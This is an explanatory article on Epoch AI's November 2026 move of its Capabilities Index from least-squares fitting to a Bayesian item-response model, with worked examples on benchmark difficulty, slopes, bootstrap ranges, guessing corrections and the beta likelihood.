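# The Epoch Capabilities Index's Switch to a Bayesian Model

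## What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures and what changed in November 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single number that estimates an AI model's general capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in artificial intelligence, calculates it by combining AI models' scores on several dozen standard tests. On 4 November 2026, Epoch announced that it had replaced the statistical method behind the index with a Bayesian one. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch claim that the change provides better-justified estimates of how uncertain each score is and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

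The new method compares two AI models directly by estimating the probability that one is more capable than the other. In *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has a 72% probability of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranked list would show Astra above both. From the probabilities, readers can also tell that its lead over Opus 5.5 could fairly easily be noise, while its lead over Fable 5.1 almost certainly is not.

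Epoch AI lists Barry as head of its Capabilities Tracking team. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, he explained that he had written about the index as an independent statistical consultant before he joined Epoch in May 2026 to manage it.

### From many benchmarks to one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Any AI model can attempt the same tasks, so the scores are comparable, and developers usually report them as percentages. A benchmark becomes less useful once it is saturated, meaning that the leading AI models all score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences are little help in judging which is better. According to Epoch AI, this typically takes one to three years.

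Epoch's own data from around the time of the index's launch show that a benchmark can be too easy or too hard to separate two models. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics word problems, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a later and smaller AI model, scored 91%. The index, which also takes other benchmarks into account, put GPT-4 about six points higher. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the same GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B both scored 1%, although the index put GPT-4 about nine points higher.

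Replacing old benchmarks with harder ones keeps the tests informative but leaves gaps in the record, because nobody runs every old AI model on every new benchmark. Models can still be compared because some have scores on both old and new benchmarks. The scores below come from the same launch-era data, and a dash means that Epoch's table had no score. FrontierMath is a set of much harder problems written by mathematicians.

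| AI model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 54% | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% | – |
| o3, high setting (April 2025) | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5, medium setting (August 2025) | – | 87% | 25% |

LLaMA-65B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but they can be compared through Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than LLaMA-65B on GSM8K and far worse than GPT-5 on OTIS Mock AIME. These overlaps also help estimate how hard the benchmarks are. If an AI model gets 82% on one and 4% on another, that is evidence that the second is much harder. The link in this table is weak because 4% is close to the lowest possible score, and models with many different levels of capability would score about the same. A benchmark of intermediate difficulty would strengthen the link. Epoch AI says it added older tests to its collection partly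 because a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more precise.

The method, which puts many tests on one scale, comes from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the work, and researchers from its AGI Safety & Alignment team collaborated on it, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent Epoch product. Epoch takes scores from tests it runs itself, independent leaderboards, and developers' reports on their own AI models. Developers can choose which results to publish, so Epoch relies on the other two sources to limit the bias. It leaves out benchmarks that rank AI models by head-to-head votes because the method needs scores between 0 and 1.

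Published counts of the benchmarks differ because the collection keeps growing. Around launch, the index used 39 benchmarks, with 1,123 results from 147 AI models. Epoch AI counts 41 benchmarks in its undated overview of the index. Larger totals may include benchmarks that the general index doesn't use, such as the 34 additional ones in Epoch's separate cybersecurity score.

### The curve that links capability to scores

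Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explained at launch that an AI model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable AI models do badly on it. These definitions appear circular. Educational testing faced the same problem long ago with students who took different exams. Its solution, item response theory (IRT), estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together by looking for values that fit all the results at once.

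IRT needs a formula that connects the two. The one in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has a capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Difficulty, which Epoch calls the EDI, is on the same scale as capability. Slope controls how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch writes capability as C, difficulty as D and slope as α. The expression exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

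When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the expected score is 1/2. Difficulty is therefore the ECI at which an AI model should score 50%. The expected score climbs towards 100% above that point, without reaching it, and falls towards zero below it.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, in which AI models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. An AI model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML, the slope times this gap is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, so the model's expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.368)), or 59%. On ARC-AGI, the product is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, and the same formula gives 72%.

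| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The printed slopes give 24% rather than 25% for ARC-AGI at ECI 140, presumably because Epoch used unrounded values. The last row also follows from the formula. An expected score of 80% requires slope × (capability − difficulty) to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386, and 20% requires −1.386. The capability gap between the two scores is therefore 2.77 divided by the slope, which is 34.7 points for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI.

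A steep benchmark separates AI models well, but only over a narrow range of ECI values. Between ECI 140 and 150, expected scores rise by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 20 on WeirdML. At much higher ECI values, WeirdML separates models better. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set an ECI record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. With the slopes above, the expected ARC-AGI scores for those two values are 99.8% and 99.3%, a gap too small to detect in practice. The expected WeirdML scores are 91% and 87%.

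*A benchmark is a sensor* estimates the loss of information using its own simplified statistical model. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, and a score of 95% only to within about 4. Most of that ratio comes from the logistic curve. The curve's steepness at any point is its slope parameter times p(1 − p), where p is the expected score. At 95% the curve is about a fifth as steep as at 50%, so the same error in the score produces an error about five times as large in estimated capability. The calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere on the curve, which the piece describes as a poor assumption near the ends.

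### How to read an ECI value

An ECI of 150 has no meaning on its own, because benchmark data cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Dividing every capability and difficulty by ten and multiplying every slope by ten would also leave them unchanged, because the product of difference and slope stays the same. For example, 0.8 × 0.46 equals 0.08 × 4.6.

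Epoch sets the index's scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The scores of these two anchor models have no uncertainty because they are fixed. The scale has no maximum, and a score of zero does not mean that a model has no ability.

Differences between ECI scores have a fairly exact meaning under the formula. The odds on a benchmark are the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%, so a score of 80% has odds of 4. Under the logistic curve, each extra ECI point multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by a constant factor. Ten points multiply them by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, whether the AI model starts at 100 or at 140. Epoch calls the scale linear in this sense. This does not mean that ten points always bring the same gain in percentage score or in anything outside the index.

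Epoch AI found that the highest ECI had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI models without that feature had advanced by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra equals roughly four months of progress at the frontier. According to Epoch, when the index launched, five points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. That relationship was observed at one date and isn't built into the formula, so it may not still hold.

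Epoch recalculates the whole index as results come in, so an AI model's ECI can change even when the only new data are about other systems. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of about 144 in the launch-era data and 147 in Epoch's September 2026 trend analysis, though new results for o3 itself may account for part of the difference. The index is also meant to measure broad capability, much as an IQ test is, so an AI model built for one specialty can be excellent at it and still get a low ECI. How far any single scale can represent general capability is open to dispute.

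### What a Bayesian method does differently

In November, Epoch kept the logistic curve but changed how it fits the curve to the data. Under the earlier, frequentist method, Epoch looked for the one set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes with the smallest squared error. The Bayesian method assigns probabilities to the different sets of values that could have produced the scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which documents separate scores in fields such as mathematics and software engineering, still uses the earlier method for part of the calculation, with the same logistic formula.

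Suppose an AI model of unknown capability correctly answers six of ten questions from a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope. Assume for now that its ECI must be 135, 140, 145, 150 or 155, and that its chance of answering each question correctly equals the expected score from the curve.

The calculation starts with a prior, the probability given to each candidate value before seeing the data. Each candidate gets 20% because there is no reason to favour one. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result if a given candidate were true. At an ECI of 145, the chance of a right answer is 0.479, so the probability of exactly six right answers in ten is 210 × 0.479⁶ × 0.521⁴, or 0.187, where 210 is the number of ways to choose which six are right. Each prior is multiplied by its likelihood, then divided by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 100%. The result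 is the posterior, the probability of each candidate given the prior and the data. This is Bayes' rule, which *Bayesian framework*, a textbook chapter, states in the same three terms.

| Candidate ECI | Prior | Chance of a right answer | Likelihood of six in ten | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 20% | 10% | 0.0001 | under 0.1% |
| 140 | 20% | 24% | 0.014 | 3.6% |
| 145 | 20% | 48% | 0.187 | 47.3% |
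| 150 | 20% | 72% | 0.175 | 44.3% |
| 155 | 20% | 88% | 0.019 | 4.8% |

Ten questions effectively rule out 135 and leave 145 and 150 almost equally likely. With so little data, the prior matters. If 150 had started with twice the weight of each of the other candidates, its posterior would have been 61%.

Readers can also use the table to answer the kind of question behind Epoch's second claim. If a rival AI model has a known ECI of 147, the probability that the example model is more capable is the sum of the last two rows, 49%. In the real index, the rival's capability is also uncertain, but the principle is the same.

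Real capabilities aren't limited to five values. If the prior is instead flat over a wide, continuous range, the same ten answers give a posterior with a 5th percentile of about 142 and a 95th percentile of about 153. The range between them is a 90% credible interval, which means that, given the prior and the likelihood, there is a 90% probability that the AI model's ECI lies between 142 and 153.

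A frequentist confidence interval looks similar but means something different. Frequentist statistics treats the AI model's capability as a fixed unknown number and assigns probabilities only to the data. Applying a standard exact method for counts to six right answers in ten, then converting the result through the curve, gives a 90% confidence interval of about 141 to 154. The 90% means that if someone repeated the ten-question test many times and built an interval from each result, at least 90% of those intervals would contain the true value. People very often misread it as the probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

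A guide to defence testing from the US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) lists "more natural interpretability" among the advantages of Bayesian methods. But a credible interval describes the world only to the extent that the prior and the likelihood are reasonable. If the ten questions were near-copies of one another, six right answers would be much weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, and the interval of 142 to 153 would be too narrow. The confidence interval would have the same problem, since it also treats the answers as independent. The Bayesian version also needs a prior, which someone has to choose and defend.

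Epoch applies Bayes' rule to every capability, difficulty and slope at once, because the benchmarks' properties aren't known in advance. It uses only benchmark scores as data, and does not assume that newer AI models, or those trained with more computing power, are more capable. Epoch publishes the mean of each AI model's posterior as that model's ECI, with a 90% credible interval.

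## How the index was calculated before the change

Until November 2026, Epoch AI fitted the index by least squares, which looks for the curve closest to the data. Anson Ho and four co-authors described the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch still refers readers to the paper for technical details. The public index used the paper's approach but had a different scale and estimated uncertainty differently.

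### Fitting the curve by least squares

For any set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, the logistic formula gives an expected score for every AI model on every benchmark. Least squares takes the gap between each observed score and its expected score, squares it, and adds up the results:

total error = sum of (observed score − expected score)² + penalty

A computer then adjusts all the values together until it can't make the total any smaller.

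WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the two benchmarks from the previous section, share a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If an AI model scored 50% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, its ECI would be 145.4 based on WeirdML alone and 149.9 based on ARC-AGI alone. If we ignore the penalty and treat the benchmarks' properties as known, three candidate values for its ECI compare as follows.

| Candidate ECI | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI | Sum of squared errors |
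|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 53% | 58% | 0.020 |
| 149 | 57% | 68% | 0.007 |
| 151 | 61% | 76% | 0.014 |

The total is smallest at about 149.2. That is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure, because on a steep curve a small change in capability produces a large error.

Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Each AI model had a capability, and each benchmark had a difficulty and a slope. They fixed two of these values to set the scale and estimated the other 253. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and the fit usually took a few seconds.

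The penalty, known as L2 regularisation, had a strength of 0.1 and grew with the square of the fitted values, which discouraged extreme ones. Without it, an AI model that scored zero on every test would have no finite best estimate, because lowering its estimated capability would always bring the expected scores closer to zero. A squared penalty gives the same best estimate as a bell-shaped prior if the errors in the scores also follow a bell curve of constant width. The old method therefore had something like a prior, but it kept only the best set of values.

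Least squares also gives a five-point error the same weight on every benchmark and at every height of the curve. This works best when errors are about the same size everywhere and follow a normal distribution. Ho and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the errors were normally distributed, as one statistical test did not reject this and three others did. The Bayesian method drops the assumption of equal errors and estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark.

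### From one anchor benchmark to two anchor models

Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande tests commonsense reasoning by having the AI model work out what an ambiguous word refers to. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 2.65.

Epoch used the two AI models as anchors instead. Writing C for capability on the paper's scale, the conversion is:

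ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The anchors are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals 23.8 ECI points. After this conversion, the paper's estimates are close to those Epoch AI used in an analysis of AI models released up to December 2025.

| AI model | Capability in the paper | Converted to ECI | ECI in Epoch's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
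| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.8 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.2 |

Epoch AI explained in reply to a reader that the index's upper anchor at launch was GPT-5 at the medium reasoning setting, with a value of 150. In the later analysis, Epoch assigned 150 to GPT-5 at the high setting instead. If the high setting is more capable, an ECI of 150 represented slightly more capability in the later analysis than at launch.

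### Which scores counted

An AI model needed scores on at least four benchmarks to be included in the fit, in both the paper and the public index. This requirement was meant to ensure enough overlap between benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues relaxed it, most estimates hardly changed, but more AI models got implausibly high or low estimates.

The public index also left out AI models released before 2023, for which Epoch AI had few scores. For its analysis of long-run trends, Epoch added some of them, requiring only three scores for each. One of these, Meta's small language model OPT-1.3B, had an estimated ECI of 50, with a range from 10 to 119. That range covers almost every AI model in the table up to GPT-3.5, so the estimate is close to useless.

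Four scores could still carry very little information, because the rule counted scores however high or low they were. An AI model that scored 1% on four hard tests would have qualified. Under the Bayesian method, only scores between 10% and 90% count towards the four.

AI models often have several scores on the same benchmark, for example because testers gave them different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Ho and colleagues used the highest score. But they listed some reasoning settings as separate entries, and so did the index at first. Epoch AI's early data had one row for GPT-5 nano at its high setting and another for GPT-5 mini at its medium setting. By September 2026, Epoch AI listed one ECI for each AI model, without specifying a setting.

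Taking the best score makes sense if the aim is to measure what an AI model can do when well configured, but it also rewards repeated testing. Suppose two settings are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The higher score will overstate the true level by 1.7 points on average. With four settings, the highest will overstate it by 3.1 points. A widely tested AI model therefore has a small advantage over one with a single score per benchmark, and resampling the selected scores afterwards can't remove it.

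### How the method held up in tests

Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about ten percentage points. When they replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the error was almost the same, at 0.0095, so the estimates evidently didn't depend much on the curve's exact shape.

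They also refitted the statistical model 100 times, each time leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks. Across these fits, the capability of the best AI models rose by a median of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all the data, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. In ECI points, that is about 13 a year, with a range of 10 to 15. Using a different benchmark as the anchor also made little difference.

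Ho and colleagues also compared the capability estimates with time horizons measured by METR, which were not part of the data behind the estimates. They fitted a line to about 60% of the AI models that had both figures and tested it on the rest. Estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is decent evidence that combining benchmarks captures more than a single benchmark does, but METR's tasks are mostly software work, so they can't validate the index as a measure of general capability.

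Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were less reliable because most AI models had scored near zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks were.

Their tests with synthetic data addressed the narrower question of whether the method would detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They simulated successive AI models whose capabilities rose steadily and then faster, along with 30 benchmarks of increasing difficulty. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and they kept only scores within bounds such as 5% to 95%. They fitted these scores as they would real ones and looked for a bend in the trend of the leading models.

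With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all the AI models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. When there was no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. Ho and colleagues concluded that the method could flag a possible acceleration for further study but could not establish that one had occurred.

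These simulations were easier than reality. They left out the near-zero and near-perfect scores common in real data. They also generated every score from a single capability number, so they couldn't show what happens when that assumption fails.

### How Epoch calculated the old ranges

The error bars in the paper came from a sensitivity analysis. Starting from the best fit, Ho and colleagues measured how far they had to shift one AI model's capability before the total error rose by 5%. They did the same for the difficulty of each benchmark. A short bar means the fit gets worse quickly as the value changes.

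The 5% threshold isn't tied to a probability. If errors are independent and equally large, a 90% confidence interval ends, by a standard approximation, where the total error has risen by about 0.25%, which is 1.645² divided by 1,071 (the number of scores minus the number of unknowns). The 5% threshold is 20 times higher, and total error grows roughly with the square of the shift, so the bars are about four and a half times as wide as a 90% interval. This multiple also assumes that the researchers refitted all the other values after each shift, which they didn't specify. The bars can show which estimates are firmer than others, but they are not confidence intervals.

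For the public index, Epoch used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeating the whole calculation on altered copies of the data. Epoch AI mentioned 500 bootstrap samples in its September 2026 trend analysis. In general, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others are missing.
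2. Fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes again.
3. Convert the result to the ECI scale, with the anchor models back at 130 and 150.
4. Repeat many times, and for each AI model take the 5th and 95th percentiles of its ECI values.

Every refit uses the same logistic formula and the same original scores, including any errors in them. The anchors are fixed, so the ranges of the other AI models include any uncertainty about the anchors. If the measured distance between the anchors shrinks by 10% in one refit, an AI model at ECI 140 moves up by about one point, while one at 90 moves down by more than four. This is one reason older and weaker AI models had such wide ranges.

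Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released one day after the paper's data ended, had an ECI of 154.0 in Epoch AI's analysis, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. With 500 resamples and the percentiles above, about 25 refits would have put it below 151.5 and about 25 above 158.4. The range extends 4.4 points above the estimate but only 2.5 below it, likely because a leading AI model has few scores on tests hard enough to set an upper limit on its estimate. When a resample leaves out some of those scores, the remaining high scores are compatible with a much higher capability. By September 2026, with more data, its ECI was 153.1 and the range had narrowed to between 151.3 and 155.1.

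The meaning of such a range depends on what Epoch resampled, which it did not specify in either analysis. If it drew individual scores, the range shows how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of scores, assuming errors are independent. If it drew whole benchmarks, the range shows how much the estimate depends on which benchmarks were included. Drawing whole benchmarks would be more cautious because it keeps together scores that can share a problem, such as faulty questions.

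In both cases the bootstrap is weakest for AI models with few scores. Any given score is missing from about 37% of resamples. An AI model with only four scores would lose all of them in 1.5% to 2% of resamples, or seven to nine times in 500. Those refits would have no data on the AI model's capability, so their estimate of it would depend on the penalty or on the optimiser's starting point. The bootstrap also uses an AI model's scores to represent all the results it might have had, and four scores represent those poorly.

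Researchers could have used simulation to check whether the ranges were about the right width. With synthetic data, they know the true capabilities and can count how often a 90% range contains them. Ho and colleagues had suitable data but used it only to study accelerations. The same test works for the new method because statisticians can also judge Bayesian methods by frequentist criteria, as the statistics notes *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* point out.

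### Comparing two AI models with the old method

The old ranges lacked a clear probabilistic basis for AI models with little data, which gives some support to Epoch's first reason for the switch. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, gives the second reason, which is that the Bayesian model "lets us compare models directly". This suggests that direct comparison was not possible before, which is only partly right.

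The ranges that Epoch published aren't enough to work out how often one model came out ahead of another across resamples. In the analysis of data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. If the two estimates varied independently and followed bell curves, Gemini 3 Pro would have led in about 73% of resamples. But both models had taken many of the same tests, so a refit that made those tests look harder would have raised both estimates. If the correlation between the estimates were 0.5, the share would be 81%, and at 0.8 it would be 91%.

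The resamples contained the missing information. Each refit estimated every AI model's capability at once, so Epoch AI could have counted how many of the 500 times Gemini 3 Pro came out ahead. That would have been simpler than what it already did to get a range for the pace of progress, which was to calculate the trend of the leading AI models separately in each of the 500 samples.

Such a count would measure how stable a ranking is when the data are resampled. A share of 80% means that the method puts A above B in four out of five resamples. The probability that A really is more capable is a different quantity, and calculating it requires a prior and a likelihood. A stable ranking can also change when new data arrive. For example, by September 2026, GPT-5.2 was 0.2 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

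The share of bootstrap resamples in which one AI model beats another can be far from the probability that it is the better model. For example, if AI model A answers none of ten questions correctly and AI model B answers one, A never beats B in any resample, because A has no correct answers to draw. But if each model's true success rate has a flat prior between 0% and 100%, Bayes' rule gives a 24% probability that A is better. The bootstrap count of zero doesn't reflect how weak the evidence from ten questions is.

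Bootstrap and Bayesian estimates of uncertainty usually agree when there is plenty of data. *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators* (Jain and Bates, 2025) showed that a bootstrap measure of a prediction's uncertainty and its Bayesian counterpart become equivalent as the amount of data grows. That measure is not a count of wins between two AI models, but the result gives some reason to expect the two methods to give similar answers for models with dozens of informative scores. They could easily disagree for a newly released model with four or five.

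## How benchmark scores enter the new model

Epoch AI has to correct each benchmark score for guessing, and move it inward if it is too close to 0 or 1, before the Bayesian method can use it. Epoch also leaves out AI models with too few informative scores. The remaining scores go into the likelihood, the formula for how probable a score is at a given level of capability. Most of these steps are uncontroversial, but the treatment of perfect scores has drawn criticism.

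### From a raw result to a usable score

The logistic curve falls towards zero for weak AI models, but on a multiple-choice test even random guessing earns marks. On questions with four options, as Epoch AI notes, the random baseline is 25%. The usual correction rescales the results so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score still counts as one:

rescaled score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

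The correction for guessing turns a raw score of 85% on a four-option test into (0.85 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 80%. Without it, an AI model that answered at random would score about 25%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that score would place the model only 11 ECI points below the benchmark's difficulty.

Some tests need almost no correction for guessing. Answers on OTIS Mock AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guesses are almost never right. In launch-era data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on this test at its medium reasoning setting, and the score stays at 0.78 after correction.

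Rescaling also enlarges errors. If an AI model guesses on 200 four-option questions, its raw score has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and dividing by 0.75 raises that to about four. About half the time the model will score below 25%, which makes its rescaled score negative.

Epoch AI then clips every score to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. A negative score or a zero becomes 0.001, a perfect score becomes 0.999, and GPT-5 mini's 0.78 stays the same. Clipping is necessary because the likelihood uses the logarithms of the score and of 1 minus the score, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

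### Why four scores must lie between 10% and 90%

An AI model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, although Epoch AI's *FAQ* still gives the old rule. GPT-5 mini's scores of 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath would both count, but GPT-5 nano's 8% on FrontierMath would not.

The limits apply after rescaling, so they correspond to raw scores of 32.5% and 92.5% on a four-option test, and 55% and 95% on a two-option test.

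The rule excludes scores near the ends because the curve is almost flat there. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, raising the expected score from 50% to 51% takes 0.4 ECI points. Going from 90% to 91% takes 1.2 points, and from 98% to 99% takes 7.

AI models with an ECI of about 135 to 156 are expected to score between 10% and 90% on ARC-AGI. WeirdML has a gentler slope, so the ECI range is wider, from about 118 to 173. Claude Fable 5.2, with an ECI of 174, would be expected to score above 90% on both benchmarks, so neither result would count towards the four it needs. The strongest AI models therefore need results on hard benchmarks to qualify, and very weak ones need results on easy benchmarks.

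AI models that qualify keep all their scores, including those near 0 and 1. These extreme scores still help show how capable an AI model is and how hard a benchmark is. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, an AI model with an ECI of 120 has an expected score of 27%, so a score of 99% is strong evidence that an AI model's ECI is above 120.

Dropping scores above 90% would also bias the estimate. Suppose an AI model's expected score is 88% on each of several benchmarks. By chance, some of its scores will be above 90% and others below. If Epoch dropped the scores above 90%, only the lower ones would remain, and it would underestimate the AI model's capability.

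The rule is still a crude measure of how much information the scores provide. It counts a score of 89% but not one of 91%, although the two are almost equally informative. It also ignores differences in slope and noise, so four qualifying scores can determine one AI model's ECI much more precisely than another's. Epoch AI uses a looser version for its scores in separate fields, requiring scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field.

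### The beta likelihood

AI models rarely score exactly what the curve predicts, so the likelihood needs a distribution of possible scores around the expected score, μ. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. A bell curve centered on 95%, by contrast, would give some probability to scores above 100%.

A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, which determine its shape. The probability density of a score y is proportional to:

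y^(a − 1) × (1 − y)^(b − 1)

Epoch sets the parameters from the expected score μ and a noise level σ:

a = μk, b = (1 − μ)k, where k = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²)

The higher the concentration k, the more closely scores cluster around μ. Because k must be positive, σ must be below 0.5.

The mean of a beta distribution is a/(a + b). Here a + b equals k, so the mean is μk/k = μ, as intended. The variance follows from the standard formula:

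variance = ab / [(a + b)² × (a + b + 1)] = μ(1 − μ) / (k + 1)

Adding 1 to k gives 1/(4σ²), so the variance is 4σ²μ(1 − μ). Its square root is the standard deviation:

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

At an expected score of 50%, the square root is 1/2, so the standard deviation is σ. The standard deviation shrinks towards zero as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%.

If σ is 0.1, 4σ² is 0.04 and k is 0.96/0.04, or 24. At μ = 0.5, a and b are both 12, and the standard deviation is ten percentage points. At μ = 0.95, a is 22.8, b is 1.2, and the standard deviation is 0.2 × √0.0475, or 4.4 points. A result five points below the expected score is therefore unremarkable at μ = 0.5 but somewhat unusual at μ = 0.95.

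With k = 24, the formula gives GPT-5 mini's score of 0.78 a density of 4.6 if the expected score is 78%, 0.8 if it is 60% and 1.0 if it is 90%. Only the ratios between these densities matter, and they shouldn't be read as probabilities. The observed score is about six times as likely under an expected score of 78% as under one of 60%, and nearly five times as likely as under one of 90%. With a slope of 0.1, expected scores of 60% and 90% correspond to capabilities about nine ECI points below and above the one that gives 78%. A single score this noisy is fairly weak evidence, so the index needs several.

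The beta likelihood changes how much high scores count. The table gives the typical error in an ECI estimated from one score, calculated from the average curvature of the log-likelihood. The calculation assumes a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1, and treats the benchmark's properties as known.

| Expected score | Error in ECI if noise is ten percentage points everywhere | Standard deviation of the score under the beta likelihood | Error in ECI under the beta likelihood |
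|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points | 10 percentage points | 4 points |
| 90% | 11 points | 6 percentage points | 6 points |
| 95% | 21 points | 4.4 percentage points | 8 points |
| 99% | 101 points | 2 percentage points | 10 points |

The old least-squares fit assumed constant noise, so a score near 99% had almost no influence on the result. Under the beta likelihood, such a score has about a sixth of the weight of a score near 50%, because weight is proportional to one over the square of the error. This is reasonable to the extent that real scores vary less near the ends of the scale, which they generally do because there is little room above 99%. But it also makes the result depend on small differences between scores close to 100%.

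When an AI model's expected score is near zero, guessing can make the noise larger than the beta likelihood allows. In the example of 200 four-option questions, a model with an expected rescaled score of 1% would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points from guessing alone. With σ = 0.1, the beta likelihood gives a standard deviation of two percentage points for the same model.

### A separate noise level for each benchmark

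Epoch estimates each benchmark's σ from how far AI models' scores fall from the curve. The estimate also depends on a prior, which matters most when a benchmark has few scores.

Part of the noise comes from the limited number of questions. The share of right answers to n independent questions has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n, which has the same form as the beta variance. A σ of 0.1 therefore corresponds to the noise of a 25-question test. On a 500-question benchmark, the limited number of questions alone would give a σ of 0.022.

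The rest may arise because one developer uses a better prompt than another, or because an AI model saw some of the questions during training. Some AI models are also better at mathematics than at writing code. Because the statistical model has only one capability number for each AI model, it treats such strengths as noise. A high σ can therefore mean that a benchmark is unreliable, or that it reliably measures something the other benchmarks don't.

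Either way, the benchmark has less effect on the estimated ECI. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, and an AI model scores 50% on benchmark A and 70% on benchmark B. The score on A alone suggests an ECI of about 145, and the score on B alone suggests about 153. The table shows the ECI with the highest combined likelihood.

| Noise on A (score 50%) | Noise on B (score 70%) | Best-fitting ECI |
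|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 149.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 145.8 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 152.5 |

If A and B are equally noisy, the estimate falls near the middle of their two values. If B has three times the noise of A, it gets about a ninth of A's weight, and the estimate stays close to A's value.

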